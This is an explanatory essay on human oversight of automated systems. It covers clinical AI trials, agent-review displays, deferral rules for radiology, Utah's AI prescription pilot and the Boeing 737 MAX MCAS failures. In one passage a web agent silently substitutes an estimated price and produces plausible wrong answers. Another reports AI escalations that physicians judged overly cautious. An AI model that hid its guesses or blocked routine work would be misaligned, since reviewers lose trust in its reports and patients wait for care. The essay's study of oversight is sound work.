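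These results are not a reliable comparison of AI with ordinary doctors. Stutz and Harris (2025) acknowledge in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* that the clinicians had no training in this unusual workflow and that the trial probably underestimates their abilities considerably. The patients were actors with constructed cases, and nobody could examine them. The reviewing physicians also didn't handle the same cases on their own, so it's unclear whether they would have done better or worse without g-AMIE.

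### Watching the conversation live

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE on real patients with a different kind of oversight. In this newer study, 100 patients of a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched each conversation live through screen sharing, because this version of AMIE told patients about possible diagnoses itself, and reading the transcript afterwards would have been too late to prevent a harmful message. The physician had to stop the conversation if someone was at risk of immediate harm, if the patient became seriously distressed by it or asked to stop, or if AMIE might cause clinical harm.

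The supervisors never stopped a conversation, but they spoke up three times: once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE, which had placed a past operation in the future. In g-AMIE's trial, reviewers couldn't ask the patient a quick question, and some complained about this in interviews.

Supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The clinic had also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints. As in g-AMIE's trial, there were no planted errors, so nobody knows whether the supervisors would have recognised a dangerous conversation.

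Live supervision also saves no physician time, because somebody has to watch the whole conversation. Giving reviewers a source helps only if they have time to read it. The doctors who later saw the patients also received the transcript, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, they reported that they hadn't had a chance to read it or its summary.

### Showing what an agent did

An AI agent that works through dozens of web pages leaves a much longer record than a medical interview, which is short enough to read in full. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how people check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. It reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

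In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI's normal display, which lists each step with text and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Participants described the record as long and repetitive.

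The second study tested three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, and a written summary linked its claims to screenshots. The third display, called a specification, had a checklist of what must be true for the answer to be correct, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized the error 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the specification. They also took longest with the specification, at almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

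Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. The mistake is understandable, because visiting the aquarium's website, finding the prices and adding them up is a sensible plan even when the agent has guessed one of the prices. A flowchart shows the plan well but may not show that a price was guessed.

For the third study, the researchers built a new display that linked a specification to the full record and highlighted the relevant text and screenshots. Each participant checked four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one. Accuracy hardly changed. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 with the old one.

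The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with either display. The two additional correct judgements with the new display came from rejecting fewer right answers. Participants who missed an error were also more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 before. All of these differences are uncertain with so few participants, but greater confidence among reviewers who miss errors is worrying for a safety check.

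The green ticks on the checklist may be partly responsible. The researchers added them by hand, based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a tick. The tick looked like the result of a check but added no new evidence. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. They could use the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have made the difference between the two displays look smaller than it would in a busy office.

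Participants wanted an overview from which they could open the details. *VArify* (2026) describes a system for food science questions that works this way. Before the answer appears, users see a summary of the context and a map of the evidence, and they open individual sources only where something looks doubtful. The design aims to avoid leaving users with a lot of checking. But if the overview is wrong and looks reasonable, users have no reason to open the sources. A firm could reduce this risk by leaving the boxes for the reviewer to tick, or by having something other than the agent decide whether a requirement is met.

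### Reviewing the requirement instead of the product

For some software, a mathematical proof can show whether a requirement is met. This is useful when a program is too large to read, for example at 100,000 lines. In formal verification, engineers write the requirement in a mathematical language, and a proof-checking program confirms that the code meets it for every possible input. Domain experts then only need to judge whether the requirement, which may fit on a page, is the right one.

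Take an invented pump that gives a patient painkillers on request. The hospital's pharmacist asks for a limit of 10 mg in an hour. An engineer writes d(t) for the number of milligrams that the pump delivers in minute t, counted from midnight, and states the requirement for every hour h of the day:

d(60h) + d(60h + 1) + … + d(60h + 59) ≤ 10

The program keeps a running total of the doses, blocks any dose that would take the total above 10 mg, and resets the total to zero at the start of each clock hour. The proof is that the total starts at zero and no step can take it above 10 mg, so the pump never delivers more than 10 mg in any clock hour. The proof is correct, and the proof checker accepts it.

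A patient can nevertheless get 10 mg at 9:59 and another 10 mg at 10:00, which makes 20 mg in two minutes. The pharmacist meant any 60 minutes in a row, so the requirement should have covered every starting minute s:

d(s) + d(s + 1) + … + d(s + 59) ≤ 10

The program fails this requirement, and checking the first proof would not have revealed the problem. The engineer may not have known that the difference matters to a patient, and the pharmacist may not have seen it in the formula. They could have found the problem by asking for the largest amount that the first requirement allows in any 60 minutes. The answer is 20 mg, which a pharmacist can judge without reading any mathematics.

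The corrected requirement is still incomplete because a pump that never delivers anything also meets it. The pharmacist and the engineer therefore also need to require that the pump deliver a requested dose whenever the limit allows it. A good way to find such gaps is to think of several obviously bad pumps and check that the requirements rule out each one.

The proof also depends on assumptions about the world outside the program. The program calculates d(t) from the motor's movement and the drug concentration a nurse entered. If the solution in the syringe is twice as strong as the nurse entered, the patient gets twice the intended dose, and the proof is still valid. The reviewer should therefore see the assumptions in plain words next to the requirements. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that participants particularly valued the list of assumptions in the specification display, and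 some used it to find errors.

This method can only partly help with head-scan software. Nobody can write a formula that separates every scan with a bleed from every scan without one, so nobody can prove that a result of "no acute haemorrhage" is true. But a hospital could require every scan to get a result or trigger a warning within five minutes, so that scans that never reach the AI server no longer look like clean ones. Engineers could try to prove that the software around the AI model meets this requirement, and a radiologist could judge whether five minutes is soon enough.

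## Choosing which cases reach the expert

Even with good evidence beside each draft, a hospital may not have enough radiologists to read every scan carefully. It then has to choose whether they read all the scans briefly or only some of them carefully.

The four common rules are to have radiologists review every case, a random sample, the cases where an error would do the most harm, or the cases where the software has low confidence in its answer. Under the last rule, called deferral, the software passes a case to a person instead of deciding it.

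A hypothetical example shows how the rules differ. The software processes 1,000 scans in a day and gets 50 wrong. In 200 high-stakes scans, an error does ten times as much harm as in the rest, perhaps because the patient takes blood thinners. The software has low confidence in 200 scans, most of which are not high-stakes.

| Type of scan | Scans | Errors | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, low confidence | 40 | 8 | 80 |
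| High stakes, high confidence | 160 | 4 | 40 |
| Ordinary, low confidence | 160 | 27 | 27 |
| Ordinary, high confidence | 640 | 11 | 11 |

Suppose the radiologists have time to read 200 scans carefully, and catch 80% of the errors in those. If they spread the same hours over all 1,000 scans, they have a fifth of the time for each and catch only 30%. Leaving false overrides aside, the four rules then give these results:

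| Rule | Scans reviewed | Errors caught (of 50) | Harm removed (of 158) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review all | 1,000 | 15 | 47 |
| Random sample | 200 | 8 | 25 |
| Highest stakes | 200 | 10 | 96 |
| Lowest confidence | 200 | 28 | 86 |

Reviewing everything would catch as many errors as deferral only if the hurried radiologists still caught 56% of them. Review by severity catches few errors but prevents the most harm. It also doesn't depend on the software's confidence being accurate, since clinicians can list the high-stakes cases in advance. Random sampling gives the least protection, but it serves another purpose that the other selective rules can't.

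### Why people miss rare errors

Experts lack the time to review everything, and doing so would also make errors rarer among the cases they see. In the example, 5% of all scans contain an error, compared with 17.5% of the low-confidence ones. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, much as airport staff search luggage for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

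Some of these misses may have been slips by people who had got used to pressing "no". In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their previous answer, and the effect largely disappeared. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that it persisted in harder searches even with corrections allowed, so letting radiologists correct their previous answer would probably not be enough to prevent these misses.

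The best-known evidence from medical imaging comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed only 12%. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because people can also read differently when they know they are in an experiment.

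An earlier laboratory experiment by Gur and colleagues, *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (2003), seems to contradict this. Readers' overall ability to distinguish diseased from healthy chest images didn't change significantly as the share with disease fell from 28% to 2%. But that measure doesn't show whether they became more reluctant to report disease.

Deferral may therefore help by giving the reviewer more time per case and by making errors more common among the cases reviewed.

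### When to send a case to a person

Confidence alone is a crude basis for deferral, because it ignores how much an error would matter and whether a person would do better. The more complete rule sends a case to a person when the machine's expected loss exceeds the person's expected loss plus the cost of the review:

p × h > q × h + r

Review is worthwhile when (p − q)h > r, where p is the chance that the machine's answer is wrong, q is the chance that the answer is wrong after review, h is the harm an error would do, and r is the cost of the review. Dividing by h gives p − q > r / h, so review must lower the chance of error by more than the ratio of its cost to the harm.

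In the example above, we count an ordinary error as one unit of harm and each review as equivalent to 0.1 units of harm. The radiologist misses a fifth of the errors, so q is a fifth of p.

For an ordinary scan with low confidence, p is 27/160, or about 17%. The machine's expected loss is 0.17. The radiologist's is 0.03, or 0.13 after adding 0.10 for the review itself, so the scan should go to the radiologist.

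For a high-stakes scan with high confidence, p is only 2.5%, but h is 10. The expected loss is 0.25 if the machine reads the scan and 0.05 if the radiologist does, or 0.15 after adding 0.1 for the review itself. This scan should also go to the radiologist, although a rule based on confidence alone would have left it with the machine. For an ordinary scan with high confidence, the machine's expected loss is about 0.02, far less than the 0.1 that review would add, so the scan should stay with the machine.

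Including the 40 scans with both high stakes and low confidence, the rule sends 360 scans to the radiologists. If they have time for only 200, they should start with the scans where each review prevents the most harm, which in this example means reading all the high-stakes scans.

A hospital has to estimate the rule's inputs well. Its estimate of q has to include false overrides and come from the kind of cases that the software defers, which are often hard for people too. The cost r isn't fixed. If a new scanner lowers the software's confidence in hundreds of scans on the same morning, each extra scan in the queue delays all those behind it.

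Two systems of nearly equal accuracy can need very different amounts of human review to reach the same reliability. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) quotes figures from READY in which one such pair needed 39.2% and 29.6% review. For 10,000 cases a month, that would be a difference of 960 reviews.

Such a gap can arise when one system's confidence scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones better than the other's do. Suppose two systems each make 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and the hospital wants people to see 80 of each system's errors. If those 80 are among the 296 least confident answers for one system and the 392 least confident for the other, people have to review 96 more cases for the second system. A hospital that compares only the accuracy of the two products would not see this extra work.

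### Errors the machine is confident about

The main weakness of deferral is that confident errors never reach the expert. In the example, the machine keeps 640 ordinary scans with high confidence and misreads 11 of them. Radiologists can't catch those 11 errors, however well they review the other 360 scans.

The hospital also can't learn about the 11 errors from the cases it reviews. The software's confidence score decides which cases the radiologists see. If a change in patients makes the software wrong but leaves its confidence high, the score is at fault, but the review queue stays the same length and the radiologists' catch rate on it may also stay the same.

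AI agents that carry out long tasks can have a similar problem. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, using a language model to annotate the records. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in only 31% of the failed runs, so a rule that calls a person only after such a flag would have missed most of these failures.

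Half of the errors began in the first 18% of the run, so a person who saw only the last step would also have been late. Wang and colleagues conclude that independent judges who read the unused evidence could detect most of these faults. That suggests triggering review based on contradictions in the record as well as the agent's own confidence. However, the study covered only failures, so it can't show how many successful runs such a trigger would interrupt.

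Random sampling can reveal confident errors because a case's chance of selection doesn't depend on its confidence score. Suppose the software keeps 640 scans a day, and its scores imply an error rate of 0.5% among them, but the true rate is about 1.7% (11 in 640). The hospital has radiologists read a random tenth of these scans, or 64 a day.

One day's sample will contain about one error, too few to show whether the software's scores are accurate. After 30 days, the radiologists will have read 1,920 scans. If the scores were accurate, these scans would contain about 10 errors, but they contain about 33. Even if the radiologists catch only 80% of them, they will find about 26, too many to be explained by chance. The hospital can then look for what the errors have in common and send that type of scan to a radiologist regardless of the score.

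The sample protects few patients directly, since nine in ten of the confident errors are outside it. Errors are also rarer among the kept scans than anywhere else, so a reviewer who expects to find nothing may miss them and report that the software is safe. The reviewers should at least read sampled scans without seeing the software's answer, and the hospital can mix in known errors to estimate how many the reviewers overlook.

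### One reader or two in breast screening

A hospital can vary how much expert review each case gets. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group of Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. According to Lund University, the software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

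The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, and excluded 19 from the analysis (HealthDay, 2026). Hernström and colleagues published the detection and workload results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the latest results, which cover interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

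| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was the same in both groups, so the rate of false alarms was no higher. This is much stronger evidence for selective review than a laboratory experiment could give, because the radiologists were screening real patients and the trial followed the women afterwards.

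The interval cancers matter most here because they can reveal mistakes at any score. If the software had given low scores to many dangerous cancers and the single reader had missed them, more women in the AI group should have been diagnosed with cancer between screenings. Interval cancers therefore give some of the same information as a random sample of low-risk cases, but the hospital has to wait two years for it.

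ecancer reports that AI-supported screening reduced cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12%. That is too strong. The difference was 11 cancers, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. What the trial did establish is that AI-supported screening was non-inferior, which the researchers had defined as raising the interval cancer rate by less than 20%.

The extra cancers found at screening are also hard to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, so without AI, many of the extra ones would probably have stayed unnoticed for the whole two years. Finding them early may save some women's lives and give others treatment they never needed. Both kinds of cancer raise sensitivity, which is measured here as the share of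 all known cancers that screening found.

A radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI's AI group, so the trial also doesn't show that software can clear low-risk mammograms by itself. The radiologists had the software's marks to help them, so the trial can't separate the benefit of the marks from the benefit of sending the riskiest cases to two readers.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has gone further and planned for most cases to have no human review at all. In January 2026, the state began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions. The rules are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), and they reduce review in three phases:

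| Phase | Cases | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Some news reports differ from these rules. Medical Economics (2026) gives the first threshold as 250 renewals per drug class, which would mean far more review. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, far less than the rules would require.

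The pilot combines the sampling in phase three with the other selective rules. The system may renew only drugs on an approved list, and may not handle controlled substances, start new prescriptions or change a treatment. It must pass a case to a physician if it finds conflicting information or possible complications, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. A second Utah pilot, by the company Legion, passes a case to a human clinician immediately at signs of suicidality, mania or pregnancy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. These triggers depend on what could happen to the patient, so they can work even when the system's confidence is high, provided it detects the sign.

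In May, the state published results from Doctronic's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

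In about 6% of all requests, the system approved a renewal when physicians would have wanted more information first, and in about 9% it escalated when they considered that unnecessary. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. That would lower the 9% figure but might raise the 6% figure. Under the deferral rule, the two shouldn't count equally, because a wrong renewal can injure a patient, while an unnecessary escalation takes a few minutes of a physician's time.

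The state also reports a more favourable figure of 97%, which is the share of cases where at least one of two physicians considered the renewal appropriate. Fierce Healthcare describes a second review only for cases where the first physician wanted more information, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. A second physician might also have objected to some of the renewals that the first one approved.

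Still, the second physicians overturned about two thirds of the objections, so ordinary disagreement between doctors may explain many of them. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, similarly says reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is reassuring about typical renewals, but the physicians judged them from information the AI had gathered. Like g-AMIE's reviewers, they could all miss a symptom the AI never asked about.

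An earlier status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents after about three months. It rated disagreements between the AI and physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most and had no robust evidence of benefit yet. The reviewing physicians work for Doctronic. The state has since begun an independent evaluation, and it has also removed one drug from the original list of 192.

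In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Perrone (2026) reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. But seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one, so no published results show what happens when expert review is reduced.

The planned thresholds are too small to rule out rare, serious errors. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous and each patient had one renewal, the chance of seeing no dangerous renewal would be 78% among the first 250 patients and 29% among the first 1,250. In phase three, 10,000 renewals a month would include about ten dangerous ones. A 5% random sample would have a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample a 65% chance. Over a year the sample would very probably include some, but by then about 120 patients would have received a dangerous renewal.

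A better plan would reduce review at different speeds for different drugs. The original list includes vitamin E and folic acid as well as apixaban and rivaroxaban, two blood thinners that can cause serious bleeding. Under the agreement, a patient who renews vitamin E counts the same towards the first 250 as one who renews a blood thinner. The state could reduce review of the vitamins quickly and keep requiring a physician's approval for blood thinners until it has much more evidence. The agreement also lists measures to track, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for them and no error rate at which full review must return.

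Utah is meanwhile considering a stricter definition of review for all clinical AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law of 24 November under which a licensed clinician must evaluate the specific output before it reaches the patient. Checking a sample or checking afterwards would not count as meaningful review, so phases two and three of the Doctronic pilot would not qualify. The draft would still allow such systems under a temporary agreement with the state, like the one Doctronic has. It also excludes review by a clinician who has too many outputs or too little time to judge each one.

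## Time to notice and act: pilots, alerts and the Boeing 737 MAX

Under Utah's draft law, a review doesn't count if the reviewer had too little time. A prescription can wait until somebody has read it, but an aircraft keeps moving while its pilots work out what is wrong. An automated system's mistake can therefore become irreversible before even a competent pilot has dealt with it.

### A time budget for stepping in

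To correct a machine, a person has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, choose a response and carry it out. Call the times for these steps N, D, C and A, and let H be the time from the start of the error until harm becomes unavoidable. The person succeeds only if

N + D + C + A < H

Suppose a patient with a brain bleed will suffer permanent damage unless surgery starts within 60 minutes of the scan. The software misses the bleed, so the scan waits in the ordinary queue for 50 minutes. The radiologist then takes 2 minutes to see the bleed and 3 to establish that it is fresh. Agreeing on surgery with a surgeon takes 5 minutes, and the surgical team needs another 20 to begin, so surgery starts 80 minutes after the scan. If the radiologist read twice as fast, surgery would start two and a half minutes earlier, still far too late.

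The average response time can be within the limit even when some pilots respond too late. If H is 10 seconds, and 90% of pilots respond to a fault in 4 seconds while the other 10% take 15 seconds, the average is 5.1 seconds, but one pilot in ten misses the limit. A designer therefore has to compare H with the slow responses of ordinary pilots, including tired and surprised ones.

Other alarms mainly make diagnosis slower. Say a fault sets off four alerts, a pilot needs 5 seconds to consider each, and only one of them points to the action that will save the aircraft. A pilot who considers the alerts in random order reaches the right one after 12.5 seconds on average and 20 at worst. If that alert came alone, the pilot would need only 5 seconds. Practice with the combination can shorten the search, but few pilots get to practise every combination.

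### MCAS and Boeing's hazard assessment

The Boeing 737 MAX entered airline service in May 2017. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing on the tail.

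*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains how MCAS worked. The system operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted, and a high reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor was enough to activate it. Pilots could stop or reverse the nose-down trim with the switches on their control wheels. But if the reading stayed high, MCAS lowered the nose again five seconds after they released the switches. To keep it from activating again, they had to disconnect the electric trim with two cutout switches and then trim the aircraft by hand.

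Boeing classed unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard. This category covers remote events that may reduce control or increase the crew's workload, and it ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The category determines how much protection the equipment, procedures and training have to provide.

The "major" rating relied on Boeing's assumption that pilots would readily recognise an unintended stabilizer movement because the trim wheel would turn, the flight path would change or the control column would become heavier. Boeing also assumed that they would immediately trim against the movement, without needing exceptional skill or strength. If it continued, Boeing expected them to recognise a "runaway stabilizer" and follow its procedure, which includes setting the cutout switches.

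Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator that moved the stabilizer as fast and for as long as an MCAS command would. The trim wheel turned, the column forces rose and the nose dropped, but the simulation left out the fault that would have caused these effects. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor can also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the wing may be about to lose lift, and can make the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's.

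Boeing told the NTSB that it was testing how pilots responded to the movement, whatever its cause. This meant that Boeing tested diagnosis under the easiest conditions. The extra alerts can also mislead pilots, because the usual response to a stick shaker is to lower the nose, and MCAS was already lowering it too far.

### Three flights with a faulty sensor reading

On a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The stick shaker activated as the nose lifted for take-off and continued for the whole flight. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose for ten seconds, and the crew trimmed it back up. This happened several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself.

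The captain then used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim. When he moved them back to normal, the problem returned almost immediately, so he turned the electric trim off again. The crew worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabilizer, and used manual trim until they landed. The captain reported the airspeed and altitude alerts and a pressure warning light to an engineer.

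On the aircraft's next flight, on 29 October, a different crew faced the same difference between the sensors. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed because the crew's instruments disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS lowered it again. The crew extended the flaps, which stops MCAS from operating, but retracted them almost two minutes later. Over the next six minutes, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The crew countered each command, but only partly for the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

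This crew had minutes to act, but MCAS kept interrupting them. It issued more than 20 commands in six minutes, an average of at least one every 18 seconds, and the pilots had to correct each one. They repeatedly noticed the nose dropping and responded, so the failure seems to have been in diagnosis. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise a runaway stabilizer from continuous movement. This movement stopped whenever they trimmed against it and then came back, which may have made it look like a different problem.

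On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew got further in responding to MCAS. Shortly after take-off, their left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right one, and the stick shaker and several alerts came on. MCAS lowered the nose for nine seconds, and about three seconds later the captain partly corrected it with the trim switches. After a second MCAS command and another correction, the crew discussed the cutout switches and appear to have used them.

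By then, the aircraft was trimmed too far nose-down, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, so the cutout switches were probably back in their normal position. The pilots may have wanted the electric trim back to help raise the nose. Five seconds after those inputs, MCAS lowered the nose again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

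The NTSB found that the crews on the three flights responded differently and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. Even the crew that landed safely worked out what to do only after several rounds of MCAS commands. Their success shows that the procedure could work, but a design that depends on it also has to protect crews who take longer.

The NTSB also cites research in which several competing alerts narrowed people's attention and delayed their responses. It compares the two accidents with the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. French investigators concluded that the sequence of failure messages on that flight did not let the crew quickly identify blocked airspeed probes as the cause or connect the messages with the right procedure. US rules already required cockpit alerts to be understandable when several appear together, but Boeing did not test multiple alerts together when it assessed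 the MCAS hazard.

### What Boeing knew and what pilots knew

Pilots can diagnose a fault faster if they know that the system behind it exists. In September 2020, Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* after an 18-month investigation that gathered an estimated 600,000 pages of records. They found that Boeing had planned to downplay MCAS, rejected an indicator light for it, and removed references to it from material for pilots. They also found that the 737 MAX's chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it.

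Boeing also had some warning that its assumptions about pilots were too optimistic. The committee's staff describe a simulator test in which one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation and judged the outcome "catastrophic". On the Ethiopian flight, the captain first used the trim switches to correct the stabilizer about 12 seconds after MCAS began to move it. He may have pulled on the column sooner, but pulling alone doesn't undo the trim.

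Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to display an "AOA DISAGREE" message when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020), however, the message worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack indicator. The message would have pointed crews to a common cause for their other alerts, though it would not have mentioned MCAS.

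Boeing's approach relied on pilots recognising the symptoms of a runaway stabilizer, but Boeing had not tested whether they would when the other alerts came on too. There was still a reasonable argument for the approach. Pilots already had a procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which they could follow from the symptoms alone without spending time finding the cause. More detail about one function among hundreds might have given them more to remember without helping them act.

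Boeing used the same assumptions for flight controls on all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance, under which pilots would take "immediate action" to relieve heavy control forces. The FAA accepted the resulting assessment, and both organisations later suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee's staff replied that if a compliant aircraft can crash twice in less than five months, the rules need fixing. That is a fair reply, but it makes the failure more worrying, because other manufacturers could have relied on the same assumptions.

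### Four seconds for a surprised pilot

The assumption about speed came partly from guidance for test flights, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), by a working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association. The guidance gives pilots at least one second to recognise a fault in the flight controls and one to three seconds to react. An international review of the 737 MAX's certification found that manufacturers seemed to treat this guidance as evidence that an airline pilot would respond correctly within four seconds.

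A test pilot knows which fault is coming and has the response ready, but an airline pilot on an ordinary flight expects no fault. The international reviewers found no studies that supported the response times in the FAA's guidance. In earlier FAA experiments, general-aviation pilots had taken many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to respond. Airline pilots in a NASA study also took much longer than the guidance gave, even for events they expected.

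Assuming a four-second response can be reasonable, since a pilot may respond that quickly to a single, familiar warning. But if an aircraft is safe only when its pilots respond within four seconds, its manufacturer needs evidence that nearly all of them will do so with every alert the fault can cause. The guidance required manufacturers to justify an assumed recognition time only if it was less than one second.

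### Changes to the aircraft and to certification

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give crews a revised runaway-stabilizer procedure. It described the effects of a faulty sensor and told pilots to leave the cutout switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. The procedure may have helped the Ethiopian crew think of the switches, but it still relied on pilots to act in time. On 13 March 2019, three days after the Ethiopian crash, the FAA grounded the aircraft.

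By November 2020, Boeing had changed the design so that much less depended on how quickly the pilots reacted. The software now compares both angle-of-attack sensors, so the failure of one does not activate MCAS. MCAS can activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, so it can't keep lowering the nose after the pilots correct it. It also stops moving the stabilizer while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column. The AOA DISAGREE message is now standard, and Boeing added or revised eight emergency procedures and proposed more training.

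The new message, procedures and training shorten N, D and C in the time budget. Comparing the sensors prevents many of the emergencies, and the limits on MCAS make H much longer. These limits are the strongest protection in an emergency because they help even a crew that never works out what happened.

The FAA adopted the principle for the stabilizer that safe flight after any foreseeable failure must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. Boeing and the FAA then found another failure that violated this principle. In extremely rare cases, a fault in the flight control computers could move the stabilizer and require timely action from the pilots. Boeing added a monitor that detects and stops erroneous stabilizer commands.

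Certification has changed more slowly. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider all the alerts that could accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop tools for checking assumptions about pilots. In 2020, Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers of new large airliners to show that they have used realistic pilot response times, based on test data, analysis or other technical validation. However, this requirement applies only after the FAA issues regulations that follow from an expert review. The law also requires the FAA to have manufacturers include airline pilots with varying levels of experience in their evaluations.

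In May 2023, GAMA's working group was still calling for a method to measure realistic response times. It found no guidance on how to check the assumptions about pilots in hazard assessments, although EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, had published a memo on this the year before. The group wants manufacturers to develop the methods. Manufacturers have the simulators and the expertise, but they also benefit if the aircraft passes, so a regulator should choose some of the fault combinations that pilots face in the tests.

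### Alerts in hospitals

A sensor fault on the 737 MAX set off many alerts at once, all with the same cause. Hospitals have a different kind of alert overload. When a doctor orders a drug, software may warn that it interacts with another drug, that the patient is allergic to it or that the dose is unusual. The doctor may get these alerts one at a time all day, most of them about risks he or she has already considered.

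The software can often hold the order until the doctor answers, which gives the hospital time that a pilot doesn't have. But every alert interrupts the doctor. Suppose a doctor gets 50 alerts a day and two of them should change the prescription. Reading each for 20 seconds takes almost 17 minutes a day, most of it on alerts that don't change the prescription. A doctor under pressure could easily start to dismiss each alert after three seconds, which takes two and a half minutes a day.

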